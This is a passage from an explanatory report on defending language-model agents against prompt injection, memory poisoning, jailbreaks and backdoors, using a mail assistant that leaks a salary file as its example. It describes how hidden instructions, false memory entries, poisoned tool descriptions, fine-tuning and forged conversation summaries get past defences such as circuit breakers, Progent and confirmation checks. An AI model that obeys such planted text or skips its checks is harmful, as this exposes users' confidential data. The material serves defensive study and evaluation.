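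| Save only what the user writes | not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted content | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | not applicable |
| Track untrusted content and block sending | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting the length of an entry was the weakest defence, because a short enough instruction still fits. The other three nearly always stopped the attack, but they interrupt it at different steps, which determines what else they are likely to stop.

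Saving only what the user writes keeps the attacker's email out of memory, but the assistant could still obey the email immediately and leak data without using memory. Nor would this defence stop a dishonest user of a shared assistant, as in the MINJA attack, because it would save the false claims in that user's own messages. Saving nothing after reading untrusted content wouldn't prevent an immediate leak either, and it wouldn't stop a dishonest user from planting false claims in a conversation that involves no outside content. Das and colleagues exclude malicious users from their study, so these are limits of the defences' scope and not failures in the tests.

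Blocking the sending step covers more routes. The software treats a session as tainted once the assistant has read the inbox or retrieved a tainted memory. It labels everything saved during a tainted session as tainted too, and blocks sending until the session ends.

Das and colleagues prove that the delayed attack can't succeed under these rules. The assistant saves the hidden instruction after reading the inbox, so the instruction gets a tainted label. Retrieving it taints the later session, and the software then blocks the message that would send the data.

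The same rules stop an email that demands an immediate leak, because reading the inbox already taints the session. A defence designed for persistent memory attacks therefore also covers ordinary indirect injection in the same assistant. The proof depends on complete labels, so the guarantee fails if any tool lets untrusted text into an apparently clean session. The rules also don't stop an employee from asking the assistant for a file in an untainted session, or a plugin from sending data over its own connection. They also prevent the assistant from replying to an email after reading it unless a person steps in.

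### When one defence helps another attack

A defence that makes another route easier to attack may reduce the total risk much less than its developers expect, or even raise it. Suppose that training cuts an attack's chance of success through email from 30% to 5% but doubles its chance through memory from 10% to 20%. An attacker who has one attempt and picks the better route would then succeed 20% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if the memory route had stayed the same.

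Das and colleagues argue that one common kind of training could strengthen the hidden instructions it is meant to weaken, once they are in memory. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than tool output. This should help against instructions hidden in emails, which reach the model as tool output. But many assistants insert retrieved memories into the system prompt at the start of a session. An instruction saved to memory from a stranger's email then appears in the part of the context that the model has been trained to give the most authority.

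The argument is plausible, but *Trojan Hippo Bench* doesn't test it. A direct test would compare versions of the same model with and without this training, and put the same false entry in the system prompt and in tool output. The benchmark's success rates can't replace that comparison, because an attack succeeds only if its text is saved and retrieved and the model then acts on it. With GPT-5-mini, attacks through the saved list succeeded only 15% of the time, although the whole list goes into the system prompt, while attacks through the searchable log succeeded 80% of the time. The low rate for the list may mean that the text was hard to save, so it shows little about how far the model trusted the entries that were there.

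CrAIBench offers some indirect support. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 2% of the time through tool output and 75% through memory, as one would expect if the model gave different authority to different parts of its context. But the memories in the published transcript were in a user message, not the system prompt, and the test didn't compare training methods. The evidence supports a concern about where developers put memories, but it doesn't yet show that training against injection has made memory attacks worse.

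*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that as adversarial training made image classifiers more robust to adversarial inputs, they became more vulnerable to backdoors. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels, so that small alterations no longer mislead it. One likely explanation is that this teaches the model to ignore faint patterns and rely on strong, consistent ones, such as a trigger that always appears with the same false label.

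Training the sign reader against deceptive stickers could therefore make it easier for a dishonest trainer to plant a response to a yellow Post-it note. The developer would see better results in every sticker test while the risk from poisoned training data grew. The result comes from image classifiers trained in a particular way, so it doesn't establish that language models face the same trade-off. Still, developers can't assume that a defence leaves untested routes unchanged, and tests of a new defence should measure those routes before and after it is added.

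## Which defences cover several routes, and what do they miss?

Most of the filters and rules in these tests have to recognise an attack, and even HARD learned its repairs from attacks that had already succeeded. A defence doesn't have to recognise an attack if it acts on something many attacks share. Some researchers train the model so that harmful answers break down however they begin. Others leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or limit what an agent can do with the data it reads.

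### Training against disturbed activations

Ordinary adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of altered input used in training. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests a variant that alters the model's activations instead of its inputs. Many different inputs may cause the same failure by producing similar activations, so training can search for activations that cause the failure without finding an input that produces them.

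Let f be the part of the model up to a chosen layer and g the part after it. An input x then gives activations f(x) and an output g(f(x)). For each training example with correct answer y, the program looks for the most damaging disturbance δ, up to a maximum size, and adjusts the weights to reduce the damage:

minimise, over the weights, the sum over all examples of [ the maximum over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

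Ordinary adversarial training adds the disturbance to the input, as in g(f(x + δ)). In the earlier two-number example of refusal, a jailbreak needed wording that lowered activity along the refusal direction from 6.4 to about 1.4. Latent adversarial training could apply that shift directly, even if nobody had found such a prompt.

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in an image classifier, trained it further on clean images, and tested it against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They compared latent training with adversarial training by each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. Latent training improved robustness to new attacks 68% more than adversarial training did. Its advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image. In a text classifier, its advantage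 was about 1% for both new attacks and backdoors.

Results for text generation were mixed. Latent training removed backdoors from Llama-2 7B Chat better than adversarial training did when using one set of conversations, but worse when using another. With some settings, both methods made a backdoor more entrenched, as did random disturbances. None of this training used the triggers, so a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have had no sign that it was getting stronger.

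Casper and colleagues didn't test latent adversarial training against jailbreaks, and they found that its results depended on the choice of layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also work on activations, but they target the production of harmful text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their activations on harmful text no longer resembled the original model's. When such a model starts a harmful answer, the answer should become incoherent or turn into a refusal.

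Let h be the original model's activations on a harmful text and h′ the new model's. Let b and b′ be the same for an ordinary text. The training reduces

c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ × ‖b − b′‖

where cos is the cosine similarity and ‖b − b′‖ is the distance between the two sets of activations. If h is (3, 4) and the model hasn't changed, the cosine is 1. If training turns h′ to (4, −3), at a right angle to h, the cosine is 0 and there is nothing left to reduce in the first term. The second term preserves the model's other abilities by keeping its activations on ordinary text where they were. During training, c₁ falls to half its starting value while c₂ rises from zero to meet it.

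Some of the harmful examples contain an answer without the request that led to it. Including the request would trigger refusal in a safety-trained model, so the training might never reach the activations that produce harmful answers.

The table gives attack success rates for Mistral 7B. The adversarially trained version had learned to resist adversarial suffixes.

| Attack | Original model | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
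|---|---|---|---|
| None, harmful request only | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Adversarial suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR, a second model rewrites the request | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Changing activations to suppress refusal | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers against suffixes, the attack it was meant for, and much worse against the others. This is good evidence that circuit breakers cover several routes to a harmful answer, including one that interferes with the model's internals. Circuit breakers lowered Mistral's score on a conversation test only from 7.60 to 7.53, while adversarial training lowered it to 6.00. But circuit breakers also raised the share of ordinary requests that models refused, from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to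 6.2% in Llama-3 8B.

#### Later tests

Circuit breakers did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. In the original tests by Zou and colleagues, one attack succeeded against circuit breakers 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. *Revisiting JBShield* cites work by Schwinn and Geisler, who made three changes to that attack and then succeeded every time against both released models. The attack searches directly over the numbers that represent a prompt's words inside the model, so it mainly threatens models that people can download.

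Fine-tuning also undoes the protection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The suppressed knowledge soon came back, and adding latent adversarial training didn't prevent this. An attacker therefore doesn't need harmful examples to remove circuit breakers, and a developer could remove them by accident.

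Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on agents with 100 requests for harmful tool calls, such as calls that would help with fraud or harassment. Circuit breakers cut compliance by more than 80%, even when the test forced the model to begin its answer with the name of the tool. But the method needs a set of outputs that the model should never produce. Zou and colleagues point out that it wouldn't help an image classifier, because no class label is harmful in itself. Much of what the mail assistant does isn't harmful in itself either. Whether it should send the salary file depends on the address, and the model's activations may look much the same in both cases.

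### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Safety training and circuit breakers leave most of a model's knowledge in its weights, where fine-tuning can recover it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biology relevant to weapons.

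The filter searched for words from a list drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. The stricter version dropped every document that contained at least two of these words, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed such documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

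O'Brien and colleagues tested them with questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. When the models had to assess each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge somewhat better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and they also did better when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers. Filtering did better on average against adversarial suffixes.

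Filtering's advantage was clearest under fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text undid the circuit breakers but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect an attacker to have more trouble getting suitable training text. The benchmark's datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000, and text with truly dangerous details should be harder to assemble than that. But nobody has measured how much effort an attacker would need.

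#### Supplying what is missing

A model that lacks certain facts can still use them if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one when they had the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read. An agent with a search tool could find such text for itself.

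This gap matters less if the text is easy to find, since a person could read it without the model. A company that hosts a filtered model can even benefit from the gap by connecting the model to a restricted database only for users it trusts. The gap is more serious if the attacker already has the dangerous text and needs help understanding it.

Circuit breakers stopped models from using the abstracts, so the two defences partly cover each other's gaps. Together they also protected better against prompts with example answers and against disturbed activations. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

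#### Which failures filtering can prevent

Filtering training data works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text, and found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because a precise fact comes from a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer could not prevent the mail assistant's leak by leaving a fact out of the training data, because the assistant needs to know how to send files to do its job.

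*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that filtering out whole documents also loses good data, because unwanted text often appears in otherwise useful documents. It filters individual tokens instead. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models. That is encouraging, but the largest current models are far bigger than those tested.

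A defence's measured durability depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. *DETER* (2026), which tries to suppress what a model learns about a subject during its original training, cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning can greatly reduce the durability reported for earlier defences. The 10,000-step figure therefore describes the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran and does not guarantee safety against other attacks.

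### Limits around the agent

An agent's operator can also limit what the agent can do, whatever its model has read or learned. Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its current task. Under this rule, the mail assistant would work with the permissions of the employee using it.

Content from outsiders needs a stricter rule. David C recommends one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. The rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do, so it couldn't open the salary file. The drawback is that it also couldn't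 look up a customer's order in company records to answer the customer's email, unless someone had given it a separate, limited way to do so.

Broad permissions can't separate good uses of a tool from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to send email. A hidden instruction can still make the agent put private data in an email that looks normal. To stop this, the system has to check each message, including where its contents and the recipient's address came from.

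#### CaMeL and the mail assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, makes such checks. Because an attacker may fool the language model, CaMeL puts the controls in ordinary software around it.

Suppose a colleague asks the mail assistant to summarise the morning's mail. A planning model reads this request but none of the emails, and writes a short program that fetches the mail, gets it summarised and shows the summary to the colleague. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. One email contains an instruction to forward the salary file. The instruction could spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, so nothing opens or sends the file.

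A fixed plan isn't enough when the user's request involves sending something. Suppose the colleague asks the assistant to send the salary file to the address in Anna's latest email. The address has to come from an email that an attacker may have written or altered. CaMeL therefore labels the address with its source and the file with a list of who may read it. The software that runs the plan passes these labels on to anything made from the data, so a summary of the salary file would have the same list of readers as the file.

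Just before the mail tool runs, the software checks the call against a policy. If the policy says that a confidential file may go only to its permitted readers, and the address doesn't belong to one of them, the software blocks the transfer. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was, because no language model takes part in it.

The same check would stop some of the assistant's other leaks. It would catch the false payroll address, because the list of readers is attached to the file and doesn't depend on the memory's contents. It would also catch the mix-up between the two Martins if the wrong one is an outsider. It would not catch the mail plugin's second copy, because the plugin sends it after the check.

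Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, write that CaMeL and similar systems have reportedly almost eliminated attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks, but that such defences have repeatedly proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks their designers had not anticipated. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies one weak point. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and some of Python's features make a plan hard to analyse before it runs, which weakens any guarantee about where data can go.

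Such restrictions can also interfere with ordinary work. Progent, a related system, has a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted tools and details, which separate software then enforces. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that the agent completed only 12% of later tasks when the list stayed fixed after a user's first request, and 68% when Progent drew up a new list for each request. CaMeL has a similar difficulty with requests such as "do what Anna's email asks", because the necessary steps are in the email, which the planning model must not read.

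### When the request, the memory or the policy is corrupted

These systems rely on some inputs being genuine. If an attacker can change the text that the software treats as the user's request, the software will enforce the attacker's wishes.

#### The request

Fei and colleagues found that this can happen in long conversations. When a conversation gets too long for the model, many agents have a model summarise the earlier part and then continue from the summary. The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted every one as a message from the user. A system that takes its permissions from the user's latest message is then relying on text that may include an attacker's words.

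In one case, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The conversation then becomes too long and is summarised. The summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent writes a new policy that allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

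The attack also works when the attacker's text contains no instruction. In another test, the user had named the account for the rent, and a notice from the attacker stated a different one. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, but policies based on the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

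A better summary may not solve the problem. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that judges text without knowing who wrote it:

P(allows a genuine record) − P(allows a forged record) ≤ D

D measures how well anyone could tell genuine texts from forged ones, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. If D is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine payment notices must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. An instruction to the model is easy to flag because genuine records rarely contain one, but a false account number is harder to flag because it looks like any other account number.

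Their remedy is to authenticate each message when the user sends it and give the policy-writing model only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. The attackers completed none of their actions in 40 test episodes. If the authentication fails, the system permits nothing, so an attacker can still halt the work. The remedy also can't help when the user leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay the account on the invoice", where only a check on who sent the invoice would help.

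#### The memory

Signatures are one way to check where a memory entry came from. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) had a server sign every entry written through the agent's normal process and ignored entries without a valid signature. This reduced the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the memory store from 93–100% to zero. But a signature shows only that an entry came through the normal process, so if the mail assistant itself saved the false payroll address from an email, the entry has a valid signature.

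For such cases, Sharma added a second defence that doesn't depend on the entry's wording. The agent answers each question five times, each time with five entries drawn at random from the 20 most relevant, and a model judges which kind of answer is in the majority. A single false entry appears in a quarter of the draws. Even if it always causes a false answer when drawn, the chance that at least three of the five answers are false is

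10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

The measured success rate was 8.0%. It was 37.8% when there were only 11 entries to draw from, because the false entry came up more often. With both defences in place, the agent answered 85% of harmless questions properly, but running it five times means each answer takes more computation.

False memories can also defeat a confirmation step. Rahman and Kim planted entries that claimed, in ordinary wording, that a safety check such as the user's approval of a purchase had already taken place. Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini skipped the check in 98% of trials, and one based on Llama-3.1-8B skipped it in 44%. Rahman and Kim infer that more capable models are easier to fool in this way, but three models from two companies are weak evidence for a trend.

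Their defence keeps a separate log that only the agent's own software can write to, and lets the agent skip a check only if the log shows that the check has already happened. This stopped every attack in their tests without blocking legitimate work. It protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to the log, and it works only if the attacker can't alter the agent's software. For the mail assistant, ordinary code should therefore ask for confirmation and record the reply. Telling the model to ask first is weaker, because a false memory can make the model act as if it had already asked.

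#### The policy

If a model writes the policy, an attacker can try to mislead that model too. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned tool descriptions in AgentDojo and tested five defences, including Progent and the similar system DRIFT. For those two, they added text meant to mislead the policy-writing models. All five defences made the attack succeed less often, but it still succeeded fairly often. The conditions favoured the attacker, who controlled the descriptions of about 40% of the tools, although all of these were rarely used.

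A planner like CaMeL's could be open to the same attack. It never reads the emails, but it needs a description of each tool. If a description contains the false rule about archiving attachments, the planner may include the extra copy in its original plan. A policy on who may read the file would still stop the copy, provided a person wrote the policy and no poisoned text influenced it.

Shi and colleagues propose a defence that checks each tool call against the user's request and earlier results. If a call looks out of place, the system treats another tool's description as a possible cause. It then plans again with the affected tool in a separate group, where the other descriptions can't influence how the model uses it. In their tests, this nearly eliminated the attack but increased token use by half.

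### Where to put the effort

David C argues for limits outside the model by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such boundary. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He therefore recommends that developers use ordinary code to limit what the model can do after a successful injection, and that they log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. If the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

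An attacker who adapts may succeed more often than the attacks in a fixed test, so the best models' low attack success rates in tests with hidden instructions don't refute this argument. Fei and colleagues cite AutoDojo, a benchmark with adaptive attackers, in which system-level defences held up best. But limits on actions don't help when the harmful result is the text of an answer. They also don't restrict someone who has downloaded the weights and can run the model without the surrounding software.

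Zou and colleagues argue for making the model itself more robust. Attackers can always find new prompts, they say, but every successful prompt has to lead the model into producing harmful output. A developer who blocks that process has to define the harmful outputs but doesn't have to predict the attacks. The protection adds no computation when the model is in use, while separate filters can be cumbersome and attackers often get past them. This is a good argument about jailbreaks, and the first tests supported it, but the later attacks show that a model can still produce harmful output after training has moved the activations that used to lead to it. The argument also helps little with actions that are harmful only in context, such as sending the right file to the wrong address.

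O'Brien and colleagues favour several layers, because each of their defences failed against something that another could stop. Their results partly support this. Filtering held up under fine-tuning but not when the prompt supplied the missing text, and circuit breakers did the reverse. But an attacker who combined the two methods used fine-tuning to remove the circuit breakers and supplied text to get around the filtering. Extra layers therefore help only to the extent that a single attacker can't defeat them in turn. Developers who release their models' weights have few other layers to add, because they can't control how people run the models. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say that managing the risks of such models may also require monitoring their use after release.

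## How are untested routes found, and how is the route behind an incident identified?

The defences described so far cover the routes their developers thought of, and sometimes others that share a step with them. Testers try to find the remaining routes before attackers do. After a failure, investigators have to work out which route led to it. Both can begin with the failure and reason backwards.

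### From the failure back to its routes

For the salary file to leak, something must have sent it to an outsider. That could be the mail tool, a plugin with its own internet connection, or a calendar tool that attaches files to invitations. If it was the mail tool, the tester asks where the outside address could have come from, such as the user's message, an email, a memory entry, a tool description, the address book or the model's own guess.

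The tester then asks who can write to each source. If suppliers can edit their own entries in the company's address book, one of them could change their displayed name to the finance director's. This route needs no hidden instruction, false memory or malicious plugin. A tester who started from known attacks on mail assistants might never look at the address book.

Some vectors need to be split further. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels for writing to an agent's memory and nine structural weaknesses that make them exploitable. Testing only one channel would leave the other three untested.

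A table of vectors against failures keeps track of the gaps. The results in this one are invented.

| Vector | Salary file leaks | Assistant deletes records | Assistant gives a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an email | 4 of 200 attempts succeeded | 0 of 60 attempts succeeded | |
| False memory entry | 31 of 100 attempts succeeded | | |
| Malicious plugin | | Plugins have no permission to delete | |
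| Altered address book | | | |
| No attacker | 2 of 50 tasks failed | | 9 of 50 tasks failed |

An empty cell means nobody has run the test, not that the assistant is safe. A zero is only slightly more reassuring, because if the true success rate were 5%, all 60 independent attempts would still fail about 4.6% of the time. The cell about permissions rests on a different kind of evidence, which holds only while the permissions don't change. Testers can get parts of such a table from *AgentCanary*, which pairs entries with impacts, and INFUSE, which labels the channel of each injection.

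### Keeping some vectors out of development

Testing a defence on the attacks used to build it mainly shows how well it handles those attacks. New examples of the same vector make a better test, but they don't show what happens when the attacker's influence enters somewhere else. To test that, the developer has to keep a whole vector out of development. For instance, the developer could build the defence using malicious emails and tool descriptions, and try false memories only when it is finished.

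If the defence fails and the developers use the failed cases to improve it, false memories are no longer a fair test, and the next test needs another vector. When only a few vectors are available, developers can build several versions of the defence, leave a different vector out of each, and test each version on the vector left out. This shows how well the method copes with unfamiliar vectors, although developers will probably use every vector they know to build the final version.

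Ideally, someone else holds the withheld attacks, because developers who know what is coming may prepare for it without meaning to.

### What tampering can reveal about unseen prompts

Testers can't try every prompt, because there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The worst behaviour found with prompts is therefore only a lower limit on the worst that prompts could cause. The paper examined whether changing a model's weights or activations could help to estimate how much worse the behaviour from untested prompts could be.

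They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of biology with dangerous uses. They kept eight versions from each method, saved at different points in training, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five used only prompts, including strings found by automated search and prompts rewritten by a second model. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one removed some weights, one fine-tuned it on unrelated text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

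The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best version from three of the methods.

| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing suppressed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

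Testing the circuit breakers only with prompts would have led to the conclusion that the knowledge was nearly gone. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent, so its resistance is of little practical use.

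In 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then ran a stricter test with a UK AI Security Institute prompt attack that only team members affiliated with the institute could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack in 60 of the 65 models.

Models that revealed more knowledge under the other four kinds of tampering also tended to reveal more under prompt attacks. The relationship was weaker for the institute's attack, but it remained clear for removing weights and for fine-tuning on unrelated text. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst prompt attack's outcome raised the prediction's correlation with the actual outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

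Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across the 11 attacks. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. But 64 of the models were snapshots from eight training runs, and a simpler explanation may be that some snapshots were easier to attack by any means.

#### When the estimate is cautious

Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what unseen prompts could recover if it recovers at least as much as they would, even if it disables refusal in a different way. When fine-tuning recovers little from a model, prompts will probably recover little too, but when it recovers a lot, there may be no prompt that does the same. The 66% for circuit breakers therefore reflects a real risk for a model that anyone can download and fine-tune, but it may greatly overstate the risk for a model behind a company's website with no fine-tuning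 service.

The five exceptions with the institute's attack show that the estimate isn't a guarantee. The comparison also used prompt attacks designed to work on any question, so a prompt tailored to one question might recover more. All 65 models came from one original model with 8 billion parameters.

Che and colleagues got similar results in a smaller experiment with jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the two. This kind of test is much less useful for failures that depend on what an agent reads. For example, fine-tuning the mail assistant's model wouldn't reveal whether a supplier can edit the address book.

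### Failures that appear several sessions later

A tester who chooses the right vector can still miss the failure by stopping too early. In a study published in *IEEE Access*, Hadis Karimipour and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

Karimipour's colleague reports in Stuff that some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of an interaction. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks in particular could escape checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. An agent could also look more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next before the attack succeeded, so a tester who saw the improvement might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

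The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) points out that simulated attacks can't show how common real ones are. It also describes an experiment by the security group Unit 42 in which indirect prompt injection altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries, carrying malicious instructions into later sessions.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, sets out the structure that such tests need. Let M_t be the agent's memory after session t, τ_t the record of everything that happened in that session, and x_t the user's request. Then

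M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where U updates the memory at the end of a session, ρ retrieves from it before a session begins, and c_t is what the agent retrieves. A false address that enters through a tool result in session 1 becomes part of τ_1 and may be saved in M_1. It can influence the agent through memory in session 2 at the earliest, and only if the request leads ρ to retrieve it. A test that empties the memory before every task therefore can't detect this failure. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* cannot change the user's requests or later tool results, which makes it easier to attribute later harm to the memory.

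Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed such an attack over 20 simulated sessions. They planted fake company compliance policies in the shared memory of three cooperating agents, which led the agents to include forbidden customer details in reports. The agents' safety score fell to 19.3% of its starting value within five sessions and stayed there.

*MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that checks on each entry as the agent saves it let through records that seem harmless but later do harm, when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears. *Hidden in Memory* describes false memories about a user that can lie dormant and return in several later conversations.

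No test can run long enough to rule out a planted memory that takes effect later, but testers can choose requests that are likely to trigger one. Working backwards from the salary leak, they would ask the system to send something to payroll. One such request may reveal more than a hundred sessions of summarising mail would.

### Two identical leaks

Suppose two companies use the same mail assistant, and each assistant sends a salary file to the same outside address with the same call to the mail tool. A hidden instruction in an email caused the first leak, and a false payroll address in the assistant's memory caused the second. To tell the two causes apart, investigators need records of what happened before each leak.

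| Record | What it shows about the two leaks | Other causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each text in the context | The address came from an email in one case and a memory entry in the other | A false rule in a tool description |
| Memory writes, with time and origin | Only the second assistant had saved the address before that day | The email or user behind a false entry |
| Tool versions | No difference | A plugin or description that changed before the leak |
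| Model version | No difference | A fault that arrived with new weights |
| Training-data history | No difference | Poisoned or badly chosen examples |

The last three records help the investigator rule out other explanations, though they don't distinguish between the two leaks. If both a plugin and the memory changed in the same week, either could be the cause.

*Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) found that the order of tool calls can also help identify memory poisoning. In the agents tested, a memory attack succeeded only if the agent looked up a stored fact before sending an email, and sessions without a leak rarely contained that sequence. This sign appears only if the agent retrieves memories through visible tool calls. It would also be less informative for an assistant that looks up saved contacts every day.

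#### Testing a suspected cause

A hostile email in the context may not have caused the leak, because the assistant may have ignored it and followed a false entry in its memory. To find out, the investigator can replay the session in an isolated copy of the system without the email, without the memory entry, and without both. If the leak stops only when the email is missing, the email caused it. If it stops when either is missing, both were needed. If it stops only when both are missing, either was enough. Because a model may act differently from run to run, each version needs several replays.

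Removing memories and replaying the incident takes a lot of computing when the agent has retrieved many of them. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that leaving out one memory at a time requires one replay per memory, with the agent's actions generated afresh each time. If two of ten memories contain the same false address, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the investigator must also try removing each of the 45 possible pairs. Together with the ten single removals, that makes 55 tests, and running each one five times takes 275 replays.

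Ahad and colleagues show that an investigation can easily attribute harm to the wrong part of a system. They applied a published attribution method to 64 cases in which a planted document had caused harm, and it attributed every case to the model. They also prove that a misaligned model with a clean memory could have produced the same session logs as an agent with a poisoned memory. This limits audits that examine only the model and its logs, but an investigator can still examine the memory.

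In the transcripts of 59 of 65 valid cases, the agents cited the planted document as their authority for including the forbidden details. But the document read like a genuine policy, and a method that looked for suspicious content found none of the responsible entries. A test based on what happens without a given entry identified 87.5% of them with no false alarms.

#### Records that mislead

An agent's own notes are weak evidence, since an attacker may have written them. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that forge the agent's stored reasoning. Only ordinary software should be able to write the records an investigator relies on, as with Rahman and Kim's log of completed checks.

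Even with an accurate log, an investigator can blame the wrong person. Microsoft (2026) found companies using links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts tell the assistant to remember a company as a source worth recommending. When someone clicks such a link, the instruction may look like the user's own message, so an investigator would need to know that it came from a link. Microsoft observed attempts on several assistants and says the technique's effectiveness varied by platform and over time.

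### Tracing a failure to training data

If the leak continues without the suspicious email and memory entries but stops when the investigator switches to an earlier version of the model, the cause is probably in the weights. The investigator can then use the training-data history to narrow the search to the data developers added between the two versions.

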